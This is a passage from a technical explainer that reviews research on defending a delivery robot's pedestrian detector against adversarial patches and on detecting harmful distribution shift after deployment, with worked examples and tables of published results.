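The training patches covered about 10% of each face. Protection was still high, at 96.53%, for patches 50% larger, but dropped quickly beyond that size. It also extended to the eyeglass frames, which are shaped nothing like a square. The defense lowered clean accuracy on road signs by about six points, or about three with the shortcut, but did not lower it on faces.

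These results are good, but the test used only 40 stop signs, so each sign changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also pasted their attacks into digital images instead of printing them. They argue that this makes the results a lower bound on robustness, because a printed sticker has to work from many viewpoints. That seems fair for the attacks they tried, though a different attack could still do better.

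### Does the position matter?

The finished pattern may do the most damage in a different place from a grey square, so *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) optimises the pattern and location together. After each change to the pattern, the method tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps whichever move raises the loss most. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a benchmark of German road signs, with patches that covered 6.25% of the image. Half of the images in each training batch had no patch.

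The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The attacker optimises the position in every case.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, unaltered | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random noise, random position | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, one fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
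| Adversarial, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, optimised position | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training the road-sign network with the patch in one fixed position gave it little protection against patches elsewhere. Its error rate was 3.0% when the patch stayed in that position and 85.6% when the patch was placed at random.

Clean accuracy didn't suffer, apart from a slight rise in error with the fixed patch on CIFAR-10. Rao and colleagues suspect this is because patched images are so unlike ordinary ones that training on them doesn't disturb the rest of what the network has learned. But they also kept every patch off the centre of the image, because they found that covering it could significantly reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues let their rectangles go anywhere, which may be why they lost some accuracy on road signs. The robot company should be prepared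 to lose some accuracy too, since a pattern on a shirt sits in the middle of the person.

An error rate of 45.1% on CIFAR-10 is still very high, but it was measured against an attacker who designs a new patch for each image. A pattern printed on a shirt can't change with every camera frame. A *universal* patch, a single pattern meant to work on all images, is closer to what the robot would face, and the same training cut the error rate against it from 74.8% to 9.1%.

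The measured error also depends on the strength of the attack. The network that failed on 45.1% of images failed on only 24.4% when the attack used fewer steps and restarts. A supplier's robustness score therefore means little without a description of the attack used to measure it.

Searching for the patch's position can multiply the number of passes through the network by five. When Rao and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget, random positions with better-optimised patterns did best on CIFAR-10, with a 35.7% error rate compared with 56.5% for the full search. On road signs, a search that needed less computation because it tried one random direction at a time did best. So a developer with limited computing power should probably start with random positions and use the available computation to optimise the patterns.

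### From classifiers to pedestrian detectors

The robot needs a detector, and a street scene may contain several people, each of whom could wear a patch, so a position search has to be repeated for every person. The usual score for a detector is *average precision* (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the people and draws fewer false boxes. Unless stated otherwise, a box here counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

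Papers disagree on whether anyone had applied patch-based adversarial training to object detectors before 2025. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) says that only a few early works had explored it, for classification. Yet *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Ad-YOLO, a 2021 method, as alternately optimising the patch and the defence through adversarial training. The disagreement is mostly about labels. Ad-YOLO learns to detect patches, so Zheng and colleagues list it under "patch detection", and Li, Zhu and colleagues count it among the methods that aren't adversarial training. When Li, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt Ad-YOLO on a different detector and attacked it with full knowledge of the defence, it scored 39.0, hardly better than an undefended detector's 37.3.

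PBCAT is an adversarial training method for detectors. Surprisingly, training on square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 under attack, slightly worse than no defence. Adding a faint bounded perturbation over the whole image raised AP to 72.8. Also cutting each patch into 64 small squares, and keeping only the half where the loss was most sensitive, raised it to 77.6. AP on unaltered images fell from 96.2 to 95.4.

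Here, an existing method that uses only bounded perturbations scored 56.1, well above training on patches alone. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on faces and road signs, where the right choice was to train on patches rather than bounded perturbations. The difference may be partly because the training patches could change each colour value by at most 64 steps out of 255, whereas a printed patch can be any colour. But the full method had the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain the result.

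The benefit also varied greatly with the design of the detector:

| Detector | Undefended | Bounded perturbations only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |

For FCOS, Li, Zhu and colleagues emphasise the 28-point lead over training on bounded perturbations, but the lead over doing nothing is four points. A company that read only the Faster R-CNN result could expect a much larger improvement than it gets with another detector.

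Using PBCAT can also be impractical because it starts from a network whose main part has already had adversarial training on a very large image collection. Li, Zhu and colleagues found no such network for the YOLO family of fast detectors, which would be a natural choice for a small robot. Where one is available, the training time is manageable. PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards for Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 hours for training on bounded perturbations.

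Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained a YOLO person detector against patches. They designed a patch against the detector, retrained the detector on it, then designed another patch against the retrained detector, repeating the process for up to five retrainings. They added one new patch per round in some runs and three in others. They also compared training on only the newest patches with training on all the patches so far.

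The AP figures here are averaged over stricter overlap requirements and use a scale from 0 to 1, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. The undefended detector scored 0.59 on unaltered images and 0.52 when plain grey squares covered part of some people. Retraining left the score on unaltered images at 0.58 or 0.59. With the simplest version of retraining, which used one new patch per round and no old ones, adversarial patches lowered the detectors' scores by an average of 0.10 more than the grey squares did.

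When Bayer and colleagues trained each detector on only three patches from the newest round, it did worse than its predecessor against the patches the predecessor had trained on. Keeping all the old patches in the training set solved this. Later detectors were generally more robust, but new patches still worked on them. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough.

That conclusion is right for what they built, but it doesn't rule out better results from a larger variety of patches. Each patch took about three and a half hours to design, so they made only a small number. The patches also stayed fixed while the detector trained on them, unlike the attacks in ordinary adversarial training.

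### Four choices about the simulated patch

Whichever version it uses, the company has to choose:

- **Size.** A larger training patch isn't necessarily safer. When Li, Zhu and colleagues doubled the width of theirs, AP under the patch attack fell from 78.3 to 63.4. They suspect that a very large patch destroys too much of the person for the detector to learn anything.
- **Number.** Bayer and colleagues gave each person in the training images a 25% chance of carrying a patch, and Li, Zhu and colleagues used 50%. If the share is too high, the detector may learn that a patch is part of a person and start to see people wherever there is a patch. If it is too low, the detector learns too little about patches.
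- **Shape.** On stop signs, Wu and colleagues got 90.5% accuracy from training on squares and 82.5% from oblongs of about the same area. On faces, the shape hardly mattered against the eyeglass attack.
- **Position.** Besides the trouble with fixed positions, a patch that is always at the centre of a person tells the detector where to draw the box. Li, Zhu and colleagues vary the position partly to remove this clue.

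None of these settings includes clothing covered in an adversarial pattern, which is the subject of *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025).

### Finding the patch and removing it

A company that prefers not to retrain its detector can put a filter in front of it that looks for a patch and covers or smooths the suspicious area. Many defences work this way, and they differ mainly in what they treat as a sign of a patch.

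SAC and PAD use a segmentation network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO detect a patch as another kind of object. LGS searches for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and Jedi searches for areas with high entropy, where the mix of pixel values is unusually dense and unpredictable. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like, so they can pick out areas that don't fit.

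Other methods work inside the detector. A patch often has to produce abnormally large intermediate values, or *features*, to outweigh the rest of the image. A method called FNC limits the size of those features so that no small area can dominate. In tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues, FNC raised average precision (AP) under a patch attack from 37.3 to 53.0, even though the attacker knew about the defence.

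These defences are attractive because the company can add most of them to an existing detector and remove them later. But the filter gives attackers another target, and methods for detecting attacks have a poor record against attackers who understand them.

### How a mask can give a proof

Every score so far comes from attacks that somebody tried, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof. PatchCleanser, a certified defence for classifiers, works because a completely covered patch has no effect.

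Take an image 224 pixels wide and high, and assume that a patch is at most 32 pixels wide and high. The developer needs a set of square masks such that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, a patch can begin up to s − 1 pixels after the nearest mask does, so each mask must have a width of at least

$$m \;=\; 32 + s - 1$$

With s = 33, the masks are 64 pixels wide. Six columns and six rows of them are enough, or 36 masks in all.

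The defence classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask, and returns the answer if all 36 agree. Otherwise, for each mask that gave a minority answer, it classifies the image again with that mask and every possible second mask. If all of those answers match the minority answer, the defence returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, the defence returns the majority answer.

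Now suppose that the classifier gets a particular unpatched image right under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. An attacker adds a patch of the permitted size. At least one mask, M, covers it completely, and the image with M in place is identical to the unpatched image with M in place. From this it follows that:

- M always produces the right answer, so if all 36 answers agree, they agree on the right one.
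- A dissenter with a wrong answer fails the second round, because M is one of the second masks and brings back the right answer.
- If the right answer is in the minority, M is a dissenter and passes the second round, because every pair that includes M hides the patch.

The proof holds for any pattern the attacker prints, so the final answer is right even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

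The defense needs to know the patch's size. If the patch is 40 pixels wide, in some positions no mask covers all of it, so M may not exist and the argument fails at its first step. Two patches far apart cause the same problem, because no single mask covers both. The developer could choose larger masks, but those hide more of the picture, so fewer images pass the test with every pair of masks.

To check an image, a developer classifies it under 666 different pairs of masks and compares the answers with the correct label. This is possible only for labelled test images, because nobody yet knows the correct label for a live camera frame. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that pass.

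Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of GTSRB road-sign images with normally trained classifiers, because a single mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. They then trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, which raised certified accuracy for one network from 4.8% to 60.0%. Under actual patch attacks, that network classified 85.7% of images correctly. The difference consists of images it classified correctly under the attacks they tried but that have no guarantee against others.

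With the 36 masks in the example, each image also needs at least 36 passes through the network. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification, so that it grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of the number of pairs of masks, but it leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

### Eleven defences compared

Until recently it was hard to compare these methods, because every paper used its own attacks and settings. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack on 11 detectors. They designed 94 patches and applied them to 94,000 images. The table gives AP for people under attacks that try to hide them, and the last column covers adaptive attacks.

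| Defence | Mean AP | Worst AP | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | Little affected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | Affected |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | More easily bypassed than Jedi |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | Affected |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
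| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | Relatively robust |

(Zmask, which looks for abnormally large features, had a mean of 56.7 and a worst score of 6.4. The remaining two defences are certified methods, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately.)

NutNet seems the strongest choice overall because it has the best average and the best worst case in the benchmark, and is among the fastest defenses. However, the averages combine very different results across detectors. On YOLOv7, NutNet slightly lowered the score, from 65.1 with no defense to 63.7.

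PAD has nearly the same average and resists adaptive attacks much better, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, in which time a robot at walking pace covers some 40 metres. Its resistance may also be partly because its complexity makes useful gradients hard for an attacker to obtain. A defence that worked even if the attacker had those gradients would be more reassuring.

Zheng and colleagues give a more encouraging explanation for Jedi and Zmask. Both look for properties that a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues found something similar. Under adaptive attack, Jedi scored 64.4, the highest of the methods that don't use adversarial training, while LGS scored only 24.1. The two papers disagree about SAC, which did fairly well in the tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues, scoring 57.1. Such disagreement isn't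 surprising, because the strength of an adaptive attack depends on who designs it.

The certified methods need a limit on the number and size of patches, so Zheng and colleagues tested them in a restricted setting with one kind of attack. With one patch per scene and a YOLOv3 detector, the certified method ObjectSeeker scored 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 for no defence. With two patches, ObjectSeeker hardly declined, scoring 68.9 to NutNet's 84.0, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. The comparison is a little unfair to ObjectSeeker, since NutNet offers no guarantee against new attacks. Still, 18 points is a large drop in score for a guarantee that holds only up to an assumed patch size.

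### Printed patches and natural-looking ones

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them with a phone from various angles, at distances of up to nine metres and in five levels of light. The defences that did well on digital images generally did well on these photographs too, except for PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at nine metres. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on, and did better in stronger light.

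This is the opposite of what the robot needs. It most needs to detect a person who is close and straight ahead, and within its operating domain it already performs worst at winter dusk.

Some adversarial patches look like a picture of a dog or a cartoon instead of a jumble of colours. Zheng and colleagues found that most defences barely helped against these natural-looking patches. SAC, for example, raised or lowered AP by less than a quarter of a point. Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the defences' training examples, which look quite unlike the natural patches, and dispute the common belief that fine detail in the pattern causes it.

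The natural-looking patches were also much weaker attacks. Undefended detectors scored 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three conventional kinds. Because these patches hide few people, their ability to get past the filter is less worrying than it first seems, at least until someone designs a stronger one.

If the examples are the problem, more varied examples should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own collection and tested them on seven kinds of patch. AP rose by 15.1 points on average. The most interesting results are for two kinds that weren't in the collection:

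| Defence | First unseen kind, before and after | Second unseen kind, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |

The average gain was about 29 points on these two unseen kinds and about 10 on the kinds in the collection. The gain on the unseen kinds was larger mainly because the defences had started from such low scores on them. This is the best evidence here that patch defences can generalise, but it is uneven. Ad-YOLO was trained on the same varied collection as SAC and still missed most people who wore the first unseen kind.

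Accuracy at locating patches is a poor guide to how well a defence protects people. NAPGuard was by far the best at locating patches, but NutNet, which was only average at this, did better at protecting the people behind them. Larger patches were also easier to locate, yet the defences protected people less well against them. The company should therefore judge a supplier's product by how many pedestrians the detector still finds, rather than by the accuracy the supplier advertises for locating patches.

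### What the robot's developer would build

The first thing to build is the distance sensor, with its rule to stop when something is close, because a printed pattern that fools the camera affects neither. None of the defences above is nearly as reliable at short range.

Next, the company would retrain its detector. A sensible recipe would leave about half of the people in the training images without patches and give the rest patches of many designs and sizes, placed at random positions, including the middle of the body. It would also add a faint perturbation over the whole image, since this made a large difference to PBCAT, and keep every old patch in the collection when adding new ones.

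The break-even calculation for robust models gives a rough idea of whether this is worthwhile. Here it treats AP as the share of pedestrians the detector handles correctly, which is only approximately right, and leaves out the cost of training. On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT lowered AP by 0.8 points on unaltered images and raised it by about 40 under attack. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the training breaks even when patches appear in about one frame in 5,000. For the bounded perturbations on CIFAR-10, the figure was one in 390. If PBCAT gained only four points under attack, as on FCOS, with the same loss on unaltered images, the break-even rate would be about one frame in 500.

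An audit that finds no patches in 3,000 independent frames only puts an upper bound of one in 1,000 on how often they appear. The company would need about 15,000 such frames, all without patches, to conclude that patches are too rare to justify the better version of this training.

A fast patch finder would be a reasonable addition. When it flags an area, the robot should slow down or stop, rather than erase the area as the benchmark does and drive on. If the finder mistakes a person for a patch, as PAD did, the robot still correctly stops for the person. The main drawback is false alarms from posters and patterned shirts, which the company would have to count before release.

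A certified defence doesn't look worthwhile for the pedestrian detector yet. It might suit a narrower task, such as recognising the signal at a crossing, where the company knows roughly how large the signal appears in the image and can justify a limit on sticker size.

Before release, the company should test the whole system on kinds of patch that it kept out of training, because scores on familiar kinds will overstate how well the system works. The company should print these patches and hold them up at one or two metres, head-on, at dusk. Someone with full access to the detector and the patch finder should also spend a few weeks trying to defeat both, and the company should record how often the robot fails to stop for a person.

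## What do you build if you expect the incoming data to drift?

In the robot company's ranking, winter dusk and rain were the only threat certain to occur. The company needs to estimate how much worse the network will do in winter, notice when conditions have changed, and respond before anyone gets hurt.

Suppose the company has extended its robots' operating domain to include night. Of its labelled photographs, 80% were taken by day and 20% at night. In winter, 40% of the frames the robots capture will be from the day and 60% from the night. The network is wrong on 2% of day frames and 10% of night frames.

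### Reweighting the old photographs

On a test set with the old mix, the error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. In winter it will be 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. The error rate nearly doubles, although the network is no worse at day scenes or night scenes than before.

The company can work this out in autumn without labelling a single new photograph. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed *importance weighting*, which weights each old example by how much more common it is in use than in training:

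$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

A day photograph gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a night photograph gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted error on the old photographs is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 3 × 10% = 6.8%, which is the winter figure. This works for any covariate shift because the training probabilities cancel. If L(x) is the average loss on input x,

$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,L(x)\;=\;\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,L(x)$$

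The weights also help you choose between networks. Suppose a second network makes errors on 4% of day frames and 5% of night frames. Its overall error rate is higher than the first network's on the old mix (4.2% against 3.6%) but will be lower in winter (4.6% against 6.8%).

A developer can put the same weights into the training loss, but in the long run this changes what a model learns only if the model is too simple to express the true relationship between inputs and answers. Large neural networks are rarely that simple, so the weights will probably help the robot company more with measuring error than with retraining.

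Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few photographs now count for a lot. The usual rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 photographs, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000, so the effective size is 500. (That is a bit optimistic here. Most of the errors are in the heavily weighted night photographs, so the old photographs are really worth fewer than 400 new ones.)

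If only 1% of the old photographs showed night, each night photograph would get a weight of 60, and the effective size would fall to about 28. If none did, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. A program that reweighted whatever photographs it had would then report the daytime error of 2%, however badly the network did at night.

Importance weighting also fails under concept drift, such as the decision to count scooter riders as pedestrians. If 5% of frames show a rider and nobody else, the weights and the estimated error don't change, but the real error rises by almost five percentage points.

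### Four ways to test for a change

Drift monitoring can catch changes that don't depend on the time of day, such as new shop signs along a street. It compares a recent batch of frames, called a *window*, with a reference sample taken when the network was working well. A statistical test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. The company raises an alarm when that probability falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

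The simplest approach tests each feature separately, such as the brightness of the frame. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the shares of old and new frames that are darker than each brightness level, and uses the largest gap. If the company has 200 old and 200 new frames, and the gap is widest at a level where 30% of the old frames and 55% of the new ones are darker, the result is 0.25. That is well above the threshold of about 0.14 for samples of this size at the 5% significance level. With 20 features, the *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by 20, which raises the threshold to about 0.18.

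Separate tests miss a change in how features combine. Perhaps wet pavements used to appear mostly in dark frames and now appear mostly in bright ones, with the overall shares of wet and dark frames unchanged. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole frames instead. It needs a function κ that scores the similarity of two frames, close to 1 for near-identical frames and close to 0 for very different ones:

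$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{\kappa}(\text{old},\text{old})+\overline{\kappa}(\text{new},\text{new})-2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

The bars denote averages over pairs. If the average score is 0.6 between old frames, 0.5 between new frames, and 0.4 between an old frame and a new one, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. To find out whether 0.3 is large, the company shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times, recalculates the result after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least 0.3.

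You can also train a classifier to tell old frames from new ones and test it on equal numbers of each that it hasn't seen. If nothing has changed, it should get about half right. A score of 118 out of 200 would suggest drift, because chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in a hundred tries. The classifier also ranks the new frames by how typical they are of the change, so a person can look at the top few to see what happened. Developers often use such a classifier to estimate importance weights, because they can't calculate the probability of a photograph directly.

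All of these tests are valid for one look at a fixed amount of data. A company that tests on Monday, adds Tuesday's frames, tests again and continues indefinitely is eventually certain to get a false alarm. *Sequential tests* allow repeated testing. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets every day that the data have changed, at odds that are fair if they haven't. If the data haven't changed, the gambler can't expect to get richer, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. A company that raises an alarm only at £20 can test as often as it likes and keep its lifetime risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. The alarm usually comes later than it would have with a single well-timed test.

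In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early and influential comparison of the single-look tests. They simulated shifts in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, including added noise and missing classes, and gave the tests between 10 and 10,000 new images. An image has too many pixels to test well directly, so they first reduced each image to a handful of numbers. The tests worked best when those numbers were the output probabilities of an ordinary trained classifier. They didn't intend these methods as a defence against attackers, and an attacker's patch that appears in one frame out of ten thousand would barely change the distribution.

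### Too many alarms

Suppose the company runs 20 independent tests a day, each at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Staff would learn to ignore the monitor within two weeks. With the Bonferroni correction, each test uses a significance level of 0.25%, and the daily chance of a false alarm falls to just under 5%, which is still about 18 days a year. In practice, features tend to rise and fall together, so the uncorrected chance would be somewhat lower than 64%.

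Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because a large enough sample makes any difference statistically significant. With a million frames on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag a gap of 0.002. The frames also have to be independent, as in the audit for attacks, so the company must space out its samples.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), two monitoring tools generally detected more shifts in aerial images when they tested a larger window of data. However, a larger window takes longer to fill, which delays the test.

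### Harmless shifts and invisible harm

Statistical significance is the wrong standard anyway, because the company cares about pedestrians rather than distributions. All four combinations are possible:

| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs look different** | The city repaints its lamp-posts | More of the work happens at night |
| **Inputs look the same** | An ordinary week | Scooter riders now count as pedestrians |

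A test on unlabelled inputs can show which row of this table the company is in, but the company needs to know which column. No such test can detect the case in the bottom-right cell. If P(X) doesn't change, neither does the distribution of anything calculated from the inputs alone, so the monitor raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing were wrong.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data and found that detectable shifts and losses of accuracy did not always occur together. Scrambling which answer belonged to which class destroyed the model's accuracy, but detection stayed at the level measured without a shift. Changing the proportions of the classes hardly affected accuracy, yet the detector caught the change wherever it moved the inputs substantially.

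A *harmful shift* is one that lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance. To detect one, the company must either obtain some new labels or assume something about the correct answers. Recent methods differ mainly in which of these approaches they use. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two methods that try to separate harmful shifts from benign ones. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the original model's errors. Prinster and colleagues use a sequential test that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when a shift is harmful.

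### Disagreement among plausible models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that needs no new labels. Many slightly different networks would fit the training photographs about equally well. On familiar scenes they give the same answers, but on unfamiliar ones the training data no longer settle the answer and the networks start to disagree. D3M uses that disagreement as a warning sign:

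1. Train the network with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over its outputs. Each draw from this distribution acts as one plausible alternative network.
2. Take a random batch of familiar inputs that weren't used for training. Draw many alternatives, find the one that disagrees most often with the main network, and record its rate of disagreement. Repeat this for many batches to get a reference list.
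3. In use, do the same with a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate falls in the top 10% of the reference list.

The robot could run this on board, since it requires no training photographs in use and little extra computation.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1), and microscope slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 10 and with 50 unlabelled cases.

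| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% → 69% | 40% → 74% | 89% → 99% |
| Detectron, also based on disagreement | 24% → 82% | 37% → 83% | 97% → 96% |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 15% → 98% | 3% → 4% | 11% → 59% |
| MMD with a learned similarity score | 9% → 27% | 24% → 5% | 42% → 69% |
| Test on the model's own outputs | 13% → 46% | 7% → 12% | 16% → 87% |

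The last row shows the approach that did best for Rabanser and colleagues. On CIFAR-10.1 it did no better than chance, detecting the shift no more often than the 10% false-alarm rate the tests allowed. So a method that detects simulated noise and missing classes can still miss a subtle change that reduces accuracy. Detectron matched or beat D3M in most columns, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain networks while it monitors.

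D3M's detection rate also varied widely between runs. On 50 heart-disease cases, its standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M needs careful tuning.

Its most useful result comes from a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018. Its performance hardly fell in later half-years, although the patients changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the incoming data, performance clearly fell, and both D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

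The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answers haven't changed, so it can't be relied on to detect the scooter problem. Disagreement can also rise when the main network happens to be right about the unfamiliar scenes. Nguyen and colleagues give a lemma for when extra disagreement implies extra error, but its condition looks impossible to meet. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on the size of the shift and ε is the model's original error, yet the proof itself uses the fact that disagreement can't rise by more than κ. The reverse does hold under their assumptions: if accuracy has fallen, some plausible model disagrees more than before. An alarm from D3M is therefore a good reason to label some frames before deciding whether to retrain.

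### A few labels go a long way

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many machine-made ones. A second model, the helper, labels a large number of frames, and the human labels correct its mistakes:

$$\text{estimated error}=\tilde e_{\text{unlabelled}}+\left(e_{\text{labelled}}-\tilde e_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

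Here ẽ is the network's error rate as judged by the helper's labels, and e is its error rate as judged by people. Suppose ẽ is 5% on 15,000 unlabelled frames from the robot. On another 1,000 frames, which people have also checked, ẽ is 4.5% and e is 6.5%. The helper's labels gave an error rate two points too low on those frames, so the corrected estimate for the 15,000 is 7%.

The helper's errors cancel on average, so a bad helper makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method relies less on the helper when its past labels have been a poor guide. The monitor then calculates a lower bound on the average error since release, which remains valid however often anyone checks it. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus the tolerance.

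Zhang and colleagues tested this by gradually adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerance at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the test.

The labels matter far more here than the helper, which saved only about 40 labels. The settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm at some point during the run, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

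This method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it would detect the scooter problem as long as people labelled riders by the new rule. But it needs correct labels for a random sample of current inputs at every step. A person can label a camera frame by looking at who is in it, but labels are much harder to get for a model that predicts deaths or loan defaults.

Its definition of harm could also surprise the robot company, because it uses the average error rate since release. Suppose the error rate is 3.6% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 6.8%, with a tolerance of two percentage points. The average doesn't exceed 5.6% until about 1,670 steps after the jump, and the alarm comes even later. Zhang and colleagues chose this definition to target persistent decline, and they cite other methods that track the current error. The company could restart the average every month, but each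 restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### A changed street or a faulty camera?

So far the frames have recorded the street accurately. Now suppose a software update darkens every daytime image. The share of dark frames rises as it would in winter, and importance weighting treats the darkened frames as night scenes. But the street is still in daylight, so the remedy is to fix the update.

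*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how damaging this confusion can be. Its example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because people are listening less, or because a failed database operation fills some listeners' records with zeros. The table shows the error in three estimates of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

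| What changed | Assume performance is unchanged | Importance weighting | Assume only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database operation failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was right, but when that assumption was wrong, the company would have done better to assume that the data had not drifted.

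Their remedy is to reproduce both changes on old data whose correct answers are known. The robot company would darken its old daytime photographs as the update did, then reweight the whole old set to match the current mix of day and night. It would measure that mix by the clock, which the fault doesn't affect. It could then run the network on the result to estimate the network's current error, and run it again without the darkening to estimate how much a repair would reduce that error.

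Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, this combined estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 1.70 percentage points, compared with 2.55 for importance weighting and 3.38 for assuming no change. In a twelve-week trial on the streaming data, the tests also helped to rank repairs. One week, a fault that affected a substantial share of the records turned out to be hardly worth fixing.

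But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The fall was unrelated to the simulated faults. The estimate holds only if the system has recorded what went wrong in the pipeline, the old data include every kind of case now arriving, and the reweighted variables capture the relevant changes in the population. Leest and colleagues also injected the faults themselves and used only tabular data, so applying their results to the darkened photographs is an extrapolation.

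### What happened in hospitals

Medicine has some of the best field evidence because hospitals record what happened to their patients. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They describe existing checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and want formal tests with known error rates instead.

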